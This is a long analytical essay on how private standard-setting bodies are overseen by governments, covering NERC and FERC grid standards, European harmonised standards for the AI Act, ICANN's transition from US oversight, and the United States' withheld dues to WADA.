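Severe cold seriously disrupted the grid in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2021. After the 2011 storm, NERC began work on a standard but dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines adequate. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. In 2019, a third of the generator owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021, power stations failed across Texas, operators cut off customers in the largest controlled blackout in US history, and hundreds of people died. NERC filed its first winter standards that June, more than ten years after the 2011 storm.

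Industry voting does not explain the original mistake, since the project ended before it reached a ballot. FERC could have ordered a winter standard at any time after 2011, as it ordered one for physical security in 2014, but it left the matter to NERC until after the Texas disaster. The power to order standards helps only if the regulator recognises the danger, and FERC seems to have relied on the same reassurance as NERC.

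FERC became more demanding afterwards. In 2023 it approved a second set of winter standards but ordered NERC to shorten the five years that existing power stations had to install frost protection. It also objected that owners could declare themselves exempt. The industry then failed to agree on the changes, and in January 2025 NERC's board invoked section 321.

The board had first used the rule in 2024, for a standard on solar and wind farms, some of which had disconnected from the grid after minor faults. Voters rejected several drafts because they disagreed about exempting older equipment that would be very expensive to adapt. After a technical conference, a revised draft passed an ordinary vote, so the board did not have to impose a text.

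### Reforms and data centres

NERC had already tried to speed up its process. In 2023 it shortened some comment periods and gave up its accreditation with the American National Standards Institute, which sets procedural rules for voluntary standards bodies. It also let its board order a standard on its own initiative. These changes saved only a modest amount of time, so the 2025 task force considered larger ones, including a standing body of 22 elected representatives to replace the current voters, public comment with no industry vote, and first drafts written by AI.

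*NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026, including a review of priorities twice a year. Carrying them out is harder because changes to the manual that governs how NERC writes standards need FERC's approval and a two-thirds vote of the existing voters. These voters, whose votes slow the process, therefore help decide whether to reduce their own power.

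Some data centres had responded to grid disturbances by suddenly cutting their demand, which made the disturbances worse. NERC had been studying the problem since 2024 and had proposed a timetable for new standards. On 16 July 2026 FERC made the timetable compulsory and ordered NERC to file by 31 December, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC based its case largely on NERC's technical work, according to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026).

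The drafts passed their final industry vote in October, three months after the order. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, and that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. By then data-centre owners also had a voice at NERC, whose board had appointed a Google employee to its main technical committee in February as a representative of large electricity users.

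### How the provinces recognise NERC

Canada has no national counterpart to FERC's approval because electricity there is mainly a provincial matter. Natural Resources Canada's *Canada’s Electric Reliability Framework* explains that the provinces individually recognise NERC, adopt or modify its standards, and arrange enforcement. Some lack the legal means to designate a body as FERC did, according to NERC's *North America*, but they can reach much the same result by agreement.

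Ontario makes the standards binding through its electricity market rules and, according to IESO's *Reliability Standards Framework*, did so before the United States had mandatory standards. Nova Scotia uses contracts. In 2006, its regulator and NERC signed a memorandum acknowledging each other's roles. In 2010, the province's main utility, Nova Scotia Power, agreed to follow the NERC standards that the regulator approved and to let a regional body working with NERC check its compliance.

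These agreements need no new legislation, but they can go out of date. Nova Scotia later transferred some of the utility's duties to an independent grid operator and replaced its regulator. In April 2026 NERC's board approved an amendment to add the new operator to the agreement and name the new regulator.

A standard binds in each jurisdiction only when the authority there approves it or local law brings it into force. If FERC approved a frost-protection standard this winter and a province approved it next winter, American power stations would have to comply a year before those in the province, which would meanwhile follow any older version. NERC plans for such differences by setting separate start dates for places that require regulatory approval and places that do not, so a standard can take effect in a province before FERC has ruled on it.

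A company operating in both countries may have to follow two versions of a standard at once. More seriously, a weakness on one side of the border can cause a blackout on the other, as happened in Ontario in 2003. Harmonisation has also been slow. In 2015, nearly 12 years after the blackout, Canada's energy ministers were still reporting progress in putting mandatory standards in place (Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference, *After the Blackout*, 2015).

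FERC has more influence over NERC than the Canadian provinces do. If FERC sends a standard back, NERC has to reconsider it, and provinces that have already adopted the original must decide whether to follow any new version. A province can reject or change a standard for its own territory, but it has far less control than FERC over NERC's rules and budget. Canadians do vote on drafts, and one option before the 2025 task force would have given them a separate sector in the standing body.

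This imbalance is easier to accept because FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards itself. If it could, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules, the provinces would sometimes be adopting text written by a foreign government. Instead, the text comes from NERC, in which the provinces' own companies and officials take part. FERC can still decide what NERC works on first. Its July 2026 order set the timetable for data-centre standards that the provinces would also have to consider, and no province had a vote on the order.

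## European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the Act does not say what level is appropriate or how to test for it. The European Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out such details. CENELEC handles electrical technology, and CEN covers most other industries. Like FERC with the North American grid, the Commission can request a standard and refuse the result but cannot write the standard itself. If the standards fail, however, the Act lets the Commission issue its own specifications, which FERC cannot do.

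### From request to legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by putting general requirements into law and leaving the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which recognised European bodies write at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, can decline a request. If they accept, a committee of experts from national standards bodies drafts the standard and puts it out for public comment. The national bodies then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more.

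European Commission officials can attend the AI committee's meetings but not vote. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials followed the committee, five of them from the unit that supervises compliance with the Act. The officials explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would otherwise lead the Commission to reject the finished standard. Such rejections were common in other fields when the Commission relied on outside consultants for its checks.

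Once the standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it fulfils the request and provides the protection the Act requires. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's number and title, but not its text, in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a system that conforms to a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. A company selling recruitment software, for example, can show that it followed the standard instead of having to persuade the regulator that its own tests prove an appropriate level of accuracy. The regulator then has to demonstrate that the software breaks the law despite following the standard. Makers of some products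 that contain AI can also avoid an outside inspection if they have applied harmonised standards covering every requirement.

A company may ignore the European standards and prove that it complies with the AI Act in another way. Listed European companies, by contrast, must follow the accounting standards that the EU endorses. The difference may be small in practice, since few firms will want to defend their own method to a regulator when they could follow a standard.

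The Commission retains control after it cites a standard. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, but it cannot edit the standard.

### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first request two years later, before the Act had passed. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described ten areas the standards had to cover, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. By 2024 the work was behind schedule.

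| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the first standard |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the Act's high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

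JTC 21's secretariat explained the delay to national officials in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025). It said the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that companies, researchers, consumer groups and others from more than 20 countries needed time to reach consensus. Public interest in AI had also brought in many experts who had never written a standard. Some of the delay therefore came from wider participation, which makes a committee more representative and which critics of standards bodies usually ask for.

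The emergency measures reduced participation again. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the technical boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip its final vote if national bodies had approved the draft during the public consultation, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The final vote normally lets national bodies check what the committee changed in response to comments. Without it, a late change to a test method could be published without any country having voted on it. This shortcut was still milder than the IASB's in October 2008, because here the public saw a draft.

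### Changing the law to fit the standards

In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards or other support tools were ready, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The proposal included cut-off dates after which the rules would apply regardless. Before those dates, how quickly a private committee worked would have helped determine when an Act of the European Parliament took effect.

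The Parliament and the member states rejected that link and chose fixed dates, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay, so JTC 21 was only partly responsible.

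Some effects of the postponement will outlast it. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers after the rules take effect, without ever meeting the requirements. Much of the burden of JTC 21's delays falls on job applicants, who had no vote in it.

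The Commission might have avoided this by writing the rules itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out two conditions for issuing "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a cited standard:

- The Commission has requested a standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
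- The Commission has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to do so within a reasonable period.

The Commission must also consult an advisory forum and put the specifications to a committee of officials from the member states. If it later cites a standard on the same subject, it has to repeal them.

JTC 21 seemed to meet the first condition when it missed the April 2025 deadline, but the Commission then set a new deadline. When August 2026 passed with only one standard published, the second condition was probably the obstacle, since the other standards were still expected. Article 41 is therefore a stronger threat against a committee that refuses to work than against one that is slow but making progress. The Commission would also need enough experts to carry out the threat. In February 2025 it used about a dozen officials to review JTC 21's drafts, and writing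 specifications for ten areas would surely take more.

### The first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a quality management standard, in June 2026. It sets out how companies should organise the development and upkeep of a high-risk system, including who is responsible and what to document, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox noted in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption of conformity extends only to Article 17, on quality management. No other standard from the request appears to have been cited by early December.

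EN 18286 was cited about 41 months after the Commission's first request, and the Commission's final check took only about four of those months. This is evidence that government approval is not the main reason standards are slow. The evidence is limited because officials had been commenting on drafts for years, and the committee must have spent some time answering them. A quality management standard is also relatively easy to approve. Article 17, for example, requires a company to have testing procedures but doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass.

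Those questions fall under the standards on accuracy, robustness and bias, where the Commission will find it harder to judge whether a committee's answer is good enough. The 2026 law also requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. These are supposed to build on the standards that JTC 21 has not yet finished.

### General-purpose models

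None of this work covers the evaluation of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for them, but the European Commission limited its 2025 request to high-risk systems. The Commission therefore also cannot issue common specifications for these models under Article 41, because it must first have requested a standard and failed to get a suitable one.

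The EU relies instead on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The code asks developers of the most capable models to test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but signing it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

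The code took about a quarter as long as EN 18286. Its authors could listen to objections and then decide, whereas JTC 21 had to win the agreement of national bodies. But the code has less legal weight, and there was no national vote on its text. This trade-off may be worthwhile for frontier models, which change every few months, but it puts a lot of trust in whoever selects the authors. The 2026 law also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the code's legal effect was too limited to need one. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

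### Standards from outside Europe

The traditional standard closest to evaluating language models is coming from outside the EU system. In late 2026, SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, was still developing ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing the quality of generative AI systems that respond to written prompts.

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each has one vote regardless of its country's size. For a full international standard, at least two-thirds of the committee members that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all the national bodies that vote, including those outside the committee, may oppose it. A technical specification, a less formal document that ISO and IEC often use for new subjects, needs only the two-thirds majority in the committee. Regulators have no vote of their own in either case, although a national body may include officials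 in its delegation.

CEN and CENELEC have agreements that let them adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards, often without changes. JTC 21 has already adopted the international standard on AI terminology. If it adopted 42119-8, and the Commission had requested a standard on the subject, the Commission could cite it. A test that China, the United States and many other countries had helped to write would then give companies a presumption of conformity with EU law. The European vote and the Commission's assessment would still serve as checks, but only after the main choices had been made.

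World trade law encourages this route. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. Foreign manufacturers then do not have to pass a different test in every market. But the agreement covers goods, and it is unsettled how far it applies to AI services sold online.

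The EU has used the exception's reasoning, if not the exception itself. ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but JTC 21 still wrote EN 18286. The international standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could do very well at managing the risk of losing money on a lending model and still refuse loans unfairly. An analyst in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) listed the debate over alignment with ISO and IEC among the threats to the presumption of conformity. A separate European standard fits the Act better, but it takes time to write and gives companies that sell worldwide a second standard to follow.

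Many of the same people can take part in both systems. Luxembourg's national AI committee, for example, gives its members access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards body, ILNAS. This access helps small countries keep the two sets of standards consistent, and it also lets a company with enough staff argue for the same test method in both committees.

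### How courts and lawmakers tightened the link

In October 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, changed the status of harmonised standards by ruling that one of them was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. The dispute began after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors cracked. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's judges could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that they could, because the standard put a directive into practice and the Commission had requested it, monitored its drafting and published its reference.

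After the ruling, the Commission could no longer treat citation as a formality. It rewrote its template for requesting standards, gave officials guidance on checking them, and began to cite standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Closer checks make a successful legal challenge less likely, but a standard is also more likely to fail them. The Commission is present in JTC 21 partly to find such failures early.

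People should presumably be able to read a standard that is part of the law. A parent who wants to know whether a toy is legally safe, for example, may need to see the standard that defines the tests. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups because there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

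The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright, and it did not order anyone to put them online. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF in 2026. A small company or a campaign group can ask the Commission for a cited standard, but the ruling does not give them access to the committee's minutes and working drafts, which would show why the committee chose a particular test.

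Free access also reduces the income of the standards bodies, many of which fund their work partly by selling documents. ISO and IEC took the Commission to court in 2024 over the disclosure of harmonised standards that contain their texts. If they lose income each time Europe gives one of their standards legal effect, and governments do not replace it, they may become less willing to let CEN and CENELEC adopt their standards.

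In ETSI, the European standards body for telecoms, companies are members and can vote directly, with larger companies generally getting more votes. EU lawmakers limited this power in a regulation adopted in December 2022. When the Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, take on the work it requires, or adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. CEN and CENELEC already relied on national votes, so the rule changed little for AI. Companies can still supply the experts who write the drafts on which the national bodies vote.

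### Who makes the value judgements

Suppose a standard must limit how much more often recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women than qualified men. A limit of five percentage points would allow a tool to reject up to 500 more women than men for every 10,000 qualified applicants of each sex, while a limit of one point would allow at most 100. The stricter limit also requires a larger test. If the tool wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified people, measuring the gap to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 280 qualified applicants of each sex, and measuring it to within one point takes about 6,900. Standard-setters cannot choose between these limits on statistical grounds alone.

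Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the ombudsman that a few large companies dominated this work. In a January 2025 report, it had found that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's papers and ensure a better balance of interests. It had asked the Commission who employed the experts, and the department responsible replied that it held no documents showing this.

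That answer is hard to reconcile with close oversight. Officials who attend a committee's meetings will know many of the participants, but without a record of participants' employers, they cannot show the public or a court whether one company's staff shaped a test that the company will have to pass.

The Commission defends its role by arguing that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity and that its own task is to make sure the standards satisfy the law. It can refuse a standard that gives too little protection, so companies do not make the final decision. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and groups representing society, and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the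 AI Act*.

The Commission's power to refuse a standard works best when the law contains a definite requirement to compare it with. The Commission could easily reject a standard that ignored sex discrimination. Rejecting a five-point limit would be harder, because the Act does not require a one-point limit and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content that satisfies the law. Consumer groups can argue for the lower figure in the committee, but they cannot vote, and attending years of meetings is a much bigger burden for them than for a large company.

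The Act could have reduced the problem by setting such limits itself, but a fixed number would suit some uses badly and would be slow to amend. The Commission could instead state in its request how much unfairness a standard may tolerate and leave the committee to design the test. Officials who answer to elected politicians would then make the value judgement in a public document, although the Commission would have to defend a number that it has so far been able to leave to others.

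On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act. But most of the AI standards were still awaiting citation, so the Commission had leverage over CEN and CENELEC, some of which it would lose once it approved the standards.

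## When one government holds the lever: internet names and anti-doping

FERC shapes the rules of a grid that Canada shares, but each province decides which rules bind its own companies. Other countries had no such choice over the internet's address system. Until 2016, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinated that system under a contract with the US government. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug tests in sport and accredits the laboratories, never had such a contract, but the United States, its largest government funder, has paid no dues since 2023.

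### The American contract

Every ending of an internet address, such as .com or .fr, has an entry in a master list called the root zone. From 2000, ICANN processed changes to the list under a contract with NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised each change, and an American company, Verisign, then edited the list. NTIA's leverage came from its right to give ICANN's work to another organisation when the contract expired. It did not choose ICANN's board or fund ICANN, whose income comes mainly from fees paid by the domain-name industry.

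NTIA used that right effectively in 2012. The previous summer, ICANN's chair had joined a company that hoped to run new domain endings, weeks after the board voted to allow many more of them. When the contract came up for renewal, NTIA announced that no bid met its requirements, which included a strict policy on conflicts of interest. ICANN kept working under an extension, so internet users were unaffected, and it won the contract that July with an improved bid.

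Foreign governments objected mainly to the principle of US control. In theory, the United States could have refused to update another country's ending, or removed the ending of a country it was fighting. It never removed one, but Iran and China had to rely on American restraint. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, several governments pressed for an intergovernmental body to take over, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 increased support for the objection. Carpenter (2016), in *contract has expired, transition arrangements are now in effect*, recalled that engineering colleagues feared the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, would claim the work, but also thought it should not stay with the US government.

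In March 2014 NTIA offered to give up its role if internet companies, engineers and users could agree on a replacement, and it ruled out any plan led by governments. Writing and carrying out the plan took more than two years. NTIA presented the handover as the last step in a policy that three administrations had supported. TechFreedom, an American campaign group, argued that the handover broke a federal ban on spending taxpayers' money on it (CircleID, 2016). Four states went to court, but according to NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016), a federal judge in Galveston, Texas, refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Verisign still edits the root zone, now under a contract with ICANN.

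### What replaced the contract

ICANN wanted the contract to end, but NTIA would not let it end until the people who depended on ICANN were satisfied with the new arrangements. This gave those people a bargaining position they had never had. ICANN's board resisted an early plan to give them the rights of members in a company, then accepted a compromise.

The bylaws now give powers to five groups: the regional bodies that hand out internet numbers, the operators of country endings, the businesses and others concerned with general endings such as .com, individual users, and governments. Any four of these groups can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its whole board. Anyone harmed by a board decision can ask outside arbitrators to rule on whether ICANN broke its bylaws. The rulings were advisory under the contract but now bind ICANN. Cases can take years. A dispute over who should run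 .web went to arbitrators in 2018, and in 2021 they sent the main question back to the board.

Governments also advise the board through the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board can depart from ordinary advice if it gives reasons, according to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*. Under ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), it can reject consensus advice only by a 60% vote, and the board and the committee must then try in good faith to find a solution they can both accept.

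Americans had argued over that percentage. A simple majority used to be enough, and in 2014 ICANN proposed raising the threshold to two-thirds. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that this would give governments a privileged position and threaten ICANN's independence. With all 16 voting directors present, the 60% compromise requires ten votes, one more than a simple majority and one fewer than two-thirds.

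The definition of consensus probably matters more. Advice counts as consensus only if no government formally objects, so any single government can deprive it of its special weight. When the other groups challenge a board decision that carried out the committee's consensus advice, governments also lose their vote among the five groups, so they do not judge a decision they helped to make.

### .xxx and .amazon

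The dispute over .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, shows how much influence the United States had under the contract. In June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate with the company that wanted to run it. That August, after receiving thousands of complaints, the US Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay. Other governments also had doubts, and in 2007 the board turned the company down. Arbitrators concluded in 2010 that the board had not applied its own policy fairly. The board approved .xxx in 2011, although ICANN's committee of governments did not support it.

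No one can say how much the American letter influenced the rejection, because the board had other reasons for caution. But the letter came from the department that would decide whether to renew ICANN's contract, so it carried an implied threat that a request from Brazil or France would not have.

With .amazon, the pressure came from other governments. The retailer Amazon applied for the domain ending in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. The United States at first blocked consensus in the committee, then declared itself neutral in July 2013, which let the other governments issue consensus advice against the application. ICANN's board rejected the application the following year.

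Amazon took the case to three arbitrators, and in 2017 two of them found that ICANN's board had relied on the governments' advice without examining whether good public-policy reasons supported it. ICANN reopened the application. Amazon offered to reserve some addresses for the region's countries and to block culturally sensitive ones. The company and the countries could not reach agreement, and the board let the application proceed in 2019.

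An AI standard-setter can learn from the arbitrators' reasoning that a board that accepts governments' advice just because governments gave it has not exercised its own judgement, and that a company that loses as a result has a fair complaint. Yet the region's governments spent seven years on the dispute and did not get the outcome they wanted. BTW Media argues that the committee has no legal veto, but that the burden of rejecting its advice can influence the board before any vote. Its example is a 2023–2025 dispute over auctions, in which the board formally rejected the committee's advice but adopted a negotiated alternative.

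ICANN remained under some American oversight after the contract ended, because it is a California non-profit and the state's attorney general supervises non-profits. In April 2020 the attorney general wrote to ICANN urging it to block the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm, and two weeks later the board did so. Many charities that used .org had also opposed the sale, so the letter may not have been decisive. By contrast, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings after the 2022 invasion, ICANN refused, saying that it had to stay neutral. If the contract had still been in force, Ukraine could also have taken the request to Washington.

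### A foundation shared by governments and sport

WADA came out of a scandal at the 1998 Tour de France, when police caught the Festina cycling team with banned drugs. Pavot (2025), in a lecture for the United Nations, calls it a hybrid, a private foundation under Swiss law that governments and sports organizations fund and run together. Its highest body is a 42-member board, split equally between the two sides, with some seats for athletes and national anti-doping agencies. A 16-member executive committee handles most business. Governments fill their seats by region, so they have to coordinate. Before the committee met in March 2026, officials from some 40 European countries agreed on a mandate for their representative, Ukraine's sports minister, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAMA 70th Meeting takes place in Strasbourg* (2026).

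WADA is a private foundation and cannot make rules for states, so governments negotiated a treaty in 2005 through UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The treaty commits them to the principles of WADA's code and to the principle that governments pay half of WADA's budget. Sports federations and national anti-doping agencies sign the code itself, but governments do not.

WADA's list of banned substances has a firmer legal status because it is an annex to the treaty. A new edition takes effect unless two-thirds of the treaty's members object, although any country can opt out. Governments therefore accept the list by doing nothing. This is much faster than EU-style endorsement, but it means that few governments have to examine the list.

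### Twenty-three swimmers

In January 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that can improve endurance. China's anti-doping agency concluded that traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. The agency did not suspend the swimmers or announce the results. WADA reviewed the file, decided it could not disprove the explanation, and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when journalists reported them.

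The small amounts and the swimmers' stay in the same hotel support WADA's decision, because they fit contamination better than deliberate doping. But nobody established how a prescription drug got into the kitchen, and WADA relied on an investigation by authorities in the swimmers' own country. Anti-doping rules normally presume that an athlete is responsible for any banned drug in their body, so rivals who had been suspended over traces could reasonably ask why these swimmers were not.

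WADA commissioned a review from Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor. He found no sign that WADA had favoured China and judged that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He also found that the Chinese agency had departed from the rules and that WADA had not raised this with the agency. Critics replied that WADA had chosen its own investigator and set his questions. This explains why Cottier's findings failed to persuade people who already distrusted WADA, though it does not make the findings wrong.

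### The unpaid dues

The United States withheld its WADA dues for 2024 under President Biden and for 2025 and 2026 under President Trump. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile. A Minute., 2026) lists the unpaid amounts as about $3.6 million, $3.8 million and $4.0 million, or $11.4 million in total. *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against An Olympic Backdrop* (Weingarten, 2026) puts the annual US dues at about 6% of WADA's budget.

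WADA can lose twice that amount because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. Matching was meant to keep the two sides equal, but it also doubles the leverage of any government that stops paying. On the 2026 figures, the loss could reach $7.9 million, or about 14% of a $56 million budget.

In February 2026 Congress set aside $3.7 million for WADA in a new law, but withheld the money until outside auditors and anti-doping experts had shown that WADA's governing bodies were doing their duty (WTOP, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). WADA's president, Witold Bańka, rejected any condition and listed the audits WADA already undergoes. But a financial audit tests whether the accounts are accurate, not whether officials had good grounds for not pursuing a doping case.

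Under WADA's statutes, a country that does not pay cannot sit on its main bodies, so the United States lost its executive committee seat in January 2025. WADA also considered a tougher rule for governments that withhold money by choice. *WADA to weigh barring Trump, U.S. officials from L.A. Olympics* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described a draft with three tiers of penalties, the harshest of which would exclude government representatives from events such as the Olympics. WADA said the rule would not apply to the 2028 games in Los Angeles, but the draft contained no such exemption.

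Even governments that had paid had doubts about this. In July 2025, legal advisers to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation with 46 members, concluded that WADA could impose consequences on states only within its own institutions (Council of Europe, *Meeting report*, 2026). That would let WADA remove a country from a committee, but probably not bar its president from a stadium. Canada's anti-doping body, CCES (2024), argued that the code should not punish governments, because they have not signed it, and that WADA should use the UNESCO treaty instead. In March 2026 WADA's executive committee postponed a decision until September, and at the end of November the rule was still a proposal.

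Without its seat on the executive committee, the United States could only ask others to vote against a change it opposed. In September 2026 the committee voted unanimously to stop a host country's anti-doping agency from choosing which athletes to test at an Olympics. The US drug policy director, Sara Carter, had written to the president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) arguing that the change would raise costs and complicate the Los Angeles games, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026).

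By then the loss of U.S. funding was also hurting WADA's finances. In February Bańka had called the agency financially very stable, but in November its chief operating officer told the board that the risk and audit committee now considered finances WADA's biggest risk, partly because Russia had not paid either. Russia blames sanctions that block its transfers. WADA had already cut some of the research grants it planned for 2026. The board nevertheless approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, 8.5% more than the forecast for 2026, with most of the increase coming from other governments and from sport. Carveth (2026) reported in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that WADA and Washington had exchanged letters in the two weeks before the meeting, but the United States still had not paid and WADA had not agreed to the audit.

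### Correction or self-interest

| | ICANN under the contract | ICANN since 2016 | WADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | Internet groups and a nominating committee | The same, but the groups can now remove it | Governments and sport |
| Who pays | Mainly the domain-name trade | Mainly the domain-name trade | Governments and sport, half each |
| How the US can apply pressure | Give the work to another body | Through its courts and state officials | Withhold its dues |

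The American case for withholding money from WADA is that governments have few other ways to sanction it. A government has at most one of the 16 votes on the executive committee, and half of WADA's board represents the sports that WADA is supposed to police. WADA also had years to answer questions about the swimmers before journalists forced it to. Both American parties supported withholding the money, so it is hard to dismiss as one president's quarrel. Congress asked for an audit, not a particular verdict on the swimmers, and athletes from every country would benefit if an audit exposed careless handling of cases.

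WADA replied, in Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, that there would be chaos if every government attached conditions to its dues. This is a better argument than its list of audits. Suppose the United States paid only if WADA reopened the swimmers' case, and China paid only if WADA left it closed. WADA could not satisfy both, and whichever country paid more would tend to win. Unconditional dues prevent that contest, but they also stop governments from using their dues to press a justified complaint.

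American motives were mixed too. Congress demands stricter enforcement of WADA's code, which the main US professional leagues and college sport do not follow. China is also one of the United States' main rivals in swimming. Carter's letter about the Los Angeles games defended the United States' interests as host, which had nothing to do with an audit.

A state acting partly out of self-interest can still be right, so a better test of its pressure is whether it would accept the same demand from a rival. NTIA's 2012 demand for conflict-of-interest rules passes this test easily, because any government would want ICANN's directors to have them. The American letter about .xxx does much worse, because the United States would hardly have let another country's voters decide which domain endings Americans could use. The demand for an audit of WADA passes in substance, but the SEC's funding warning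 to the IFRS Foundation passes only in part, because the SEC also used it to attack the foundation's work on climate.

It also matters who the pressure harms. When NTIA refused ICANN's bid, nearly all the harm fell on ICANN, which could end the dispute by changing its own rules. When the United States withholds its anti-doping dues, much of the harm falls on researchers who lose grants and athletes who rely on good tests, none of whom can order an audit.

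The United States also had a stronger lever over ICANN than it has over WADA. NTIA could have hired another organisation, so ICANN had to take its demands seriously, and in 2014 NTIA could make better accountability to others a condition of its departure. The United States has no other global anti-doping agency to turn to, and WADA has found other donors. The IOC has also put pressure on the United States. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it reserved the right to take them back if the United States undermined WADA's authority.

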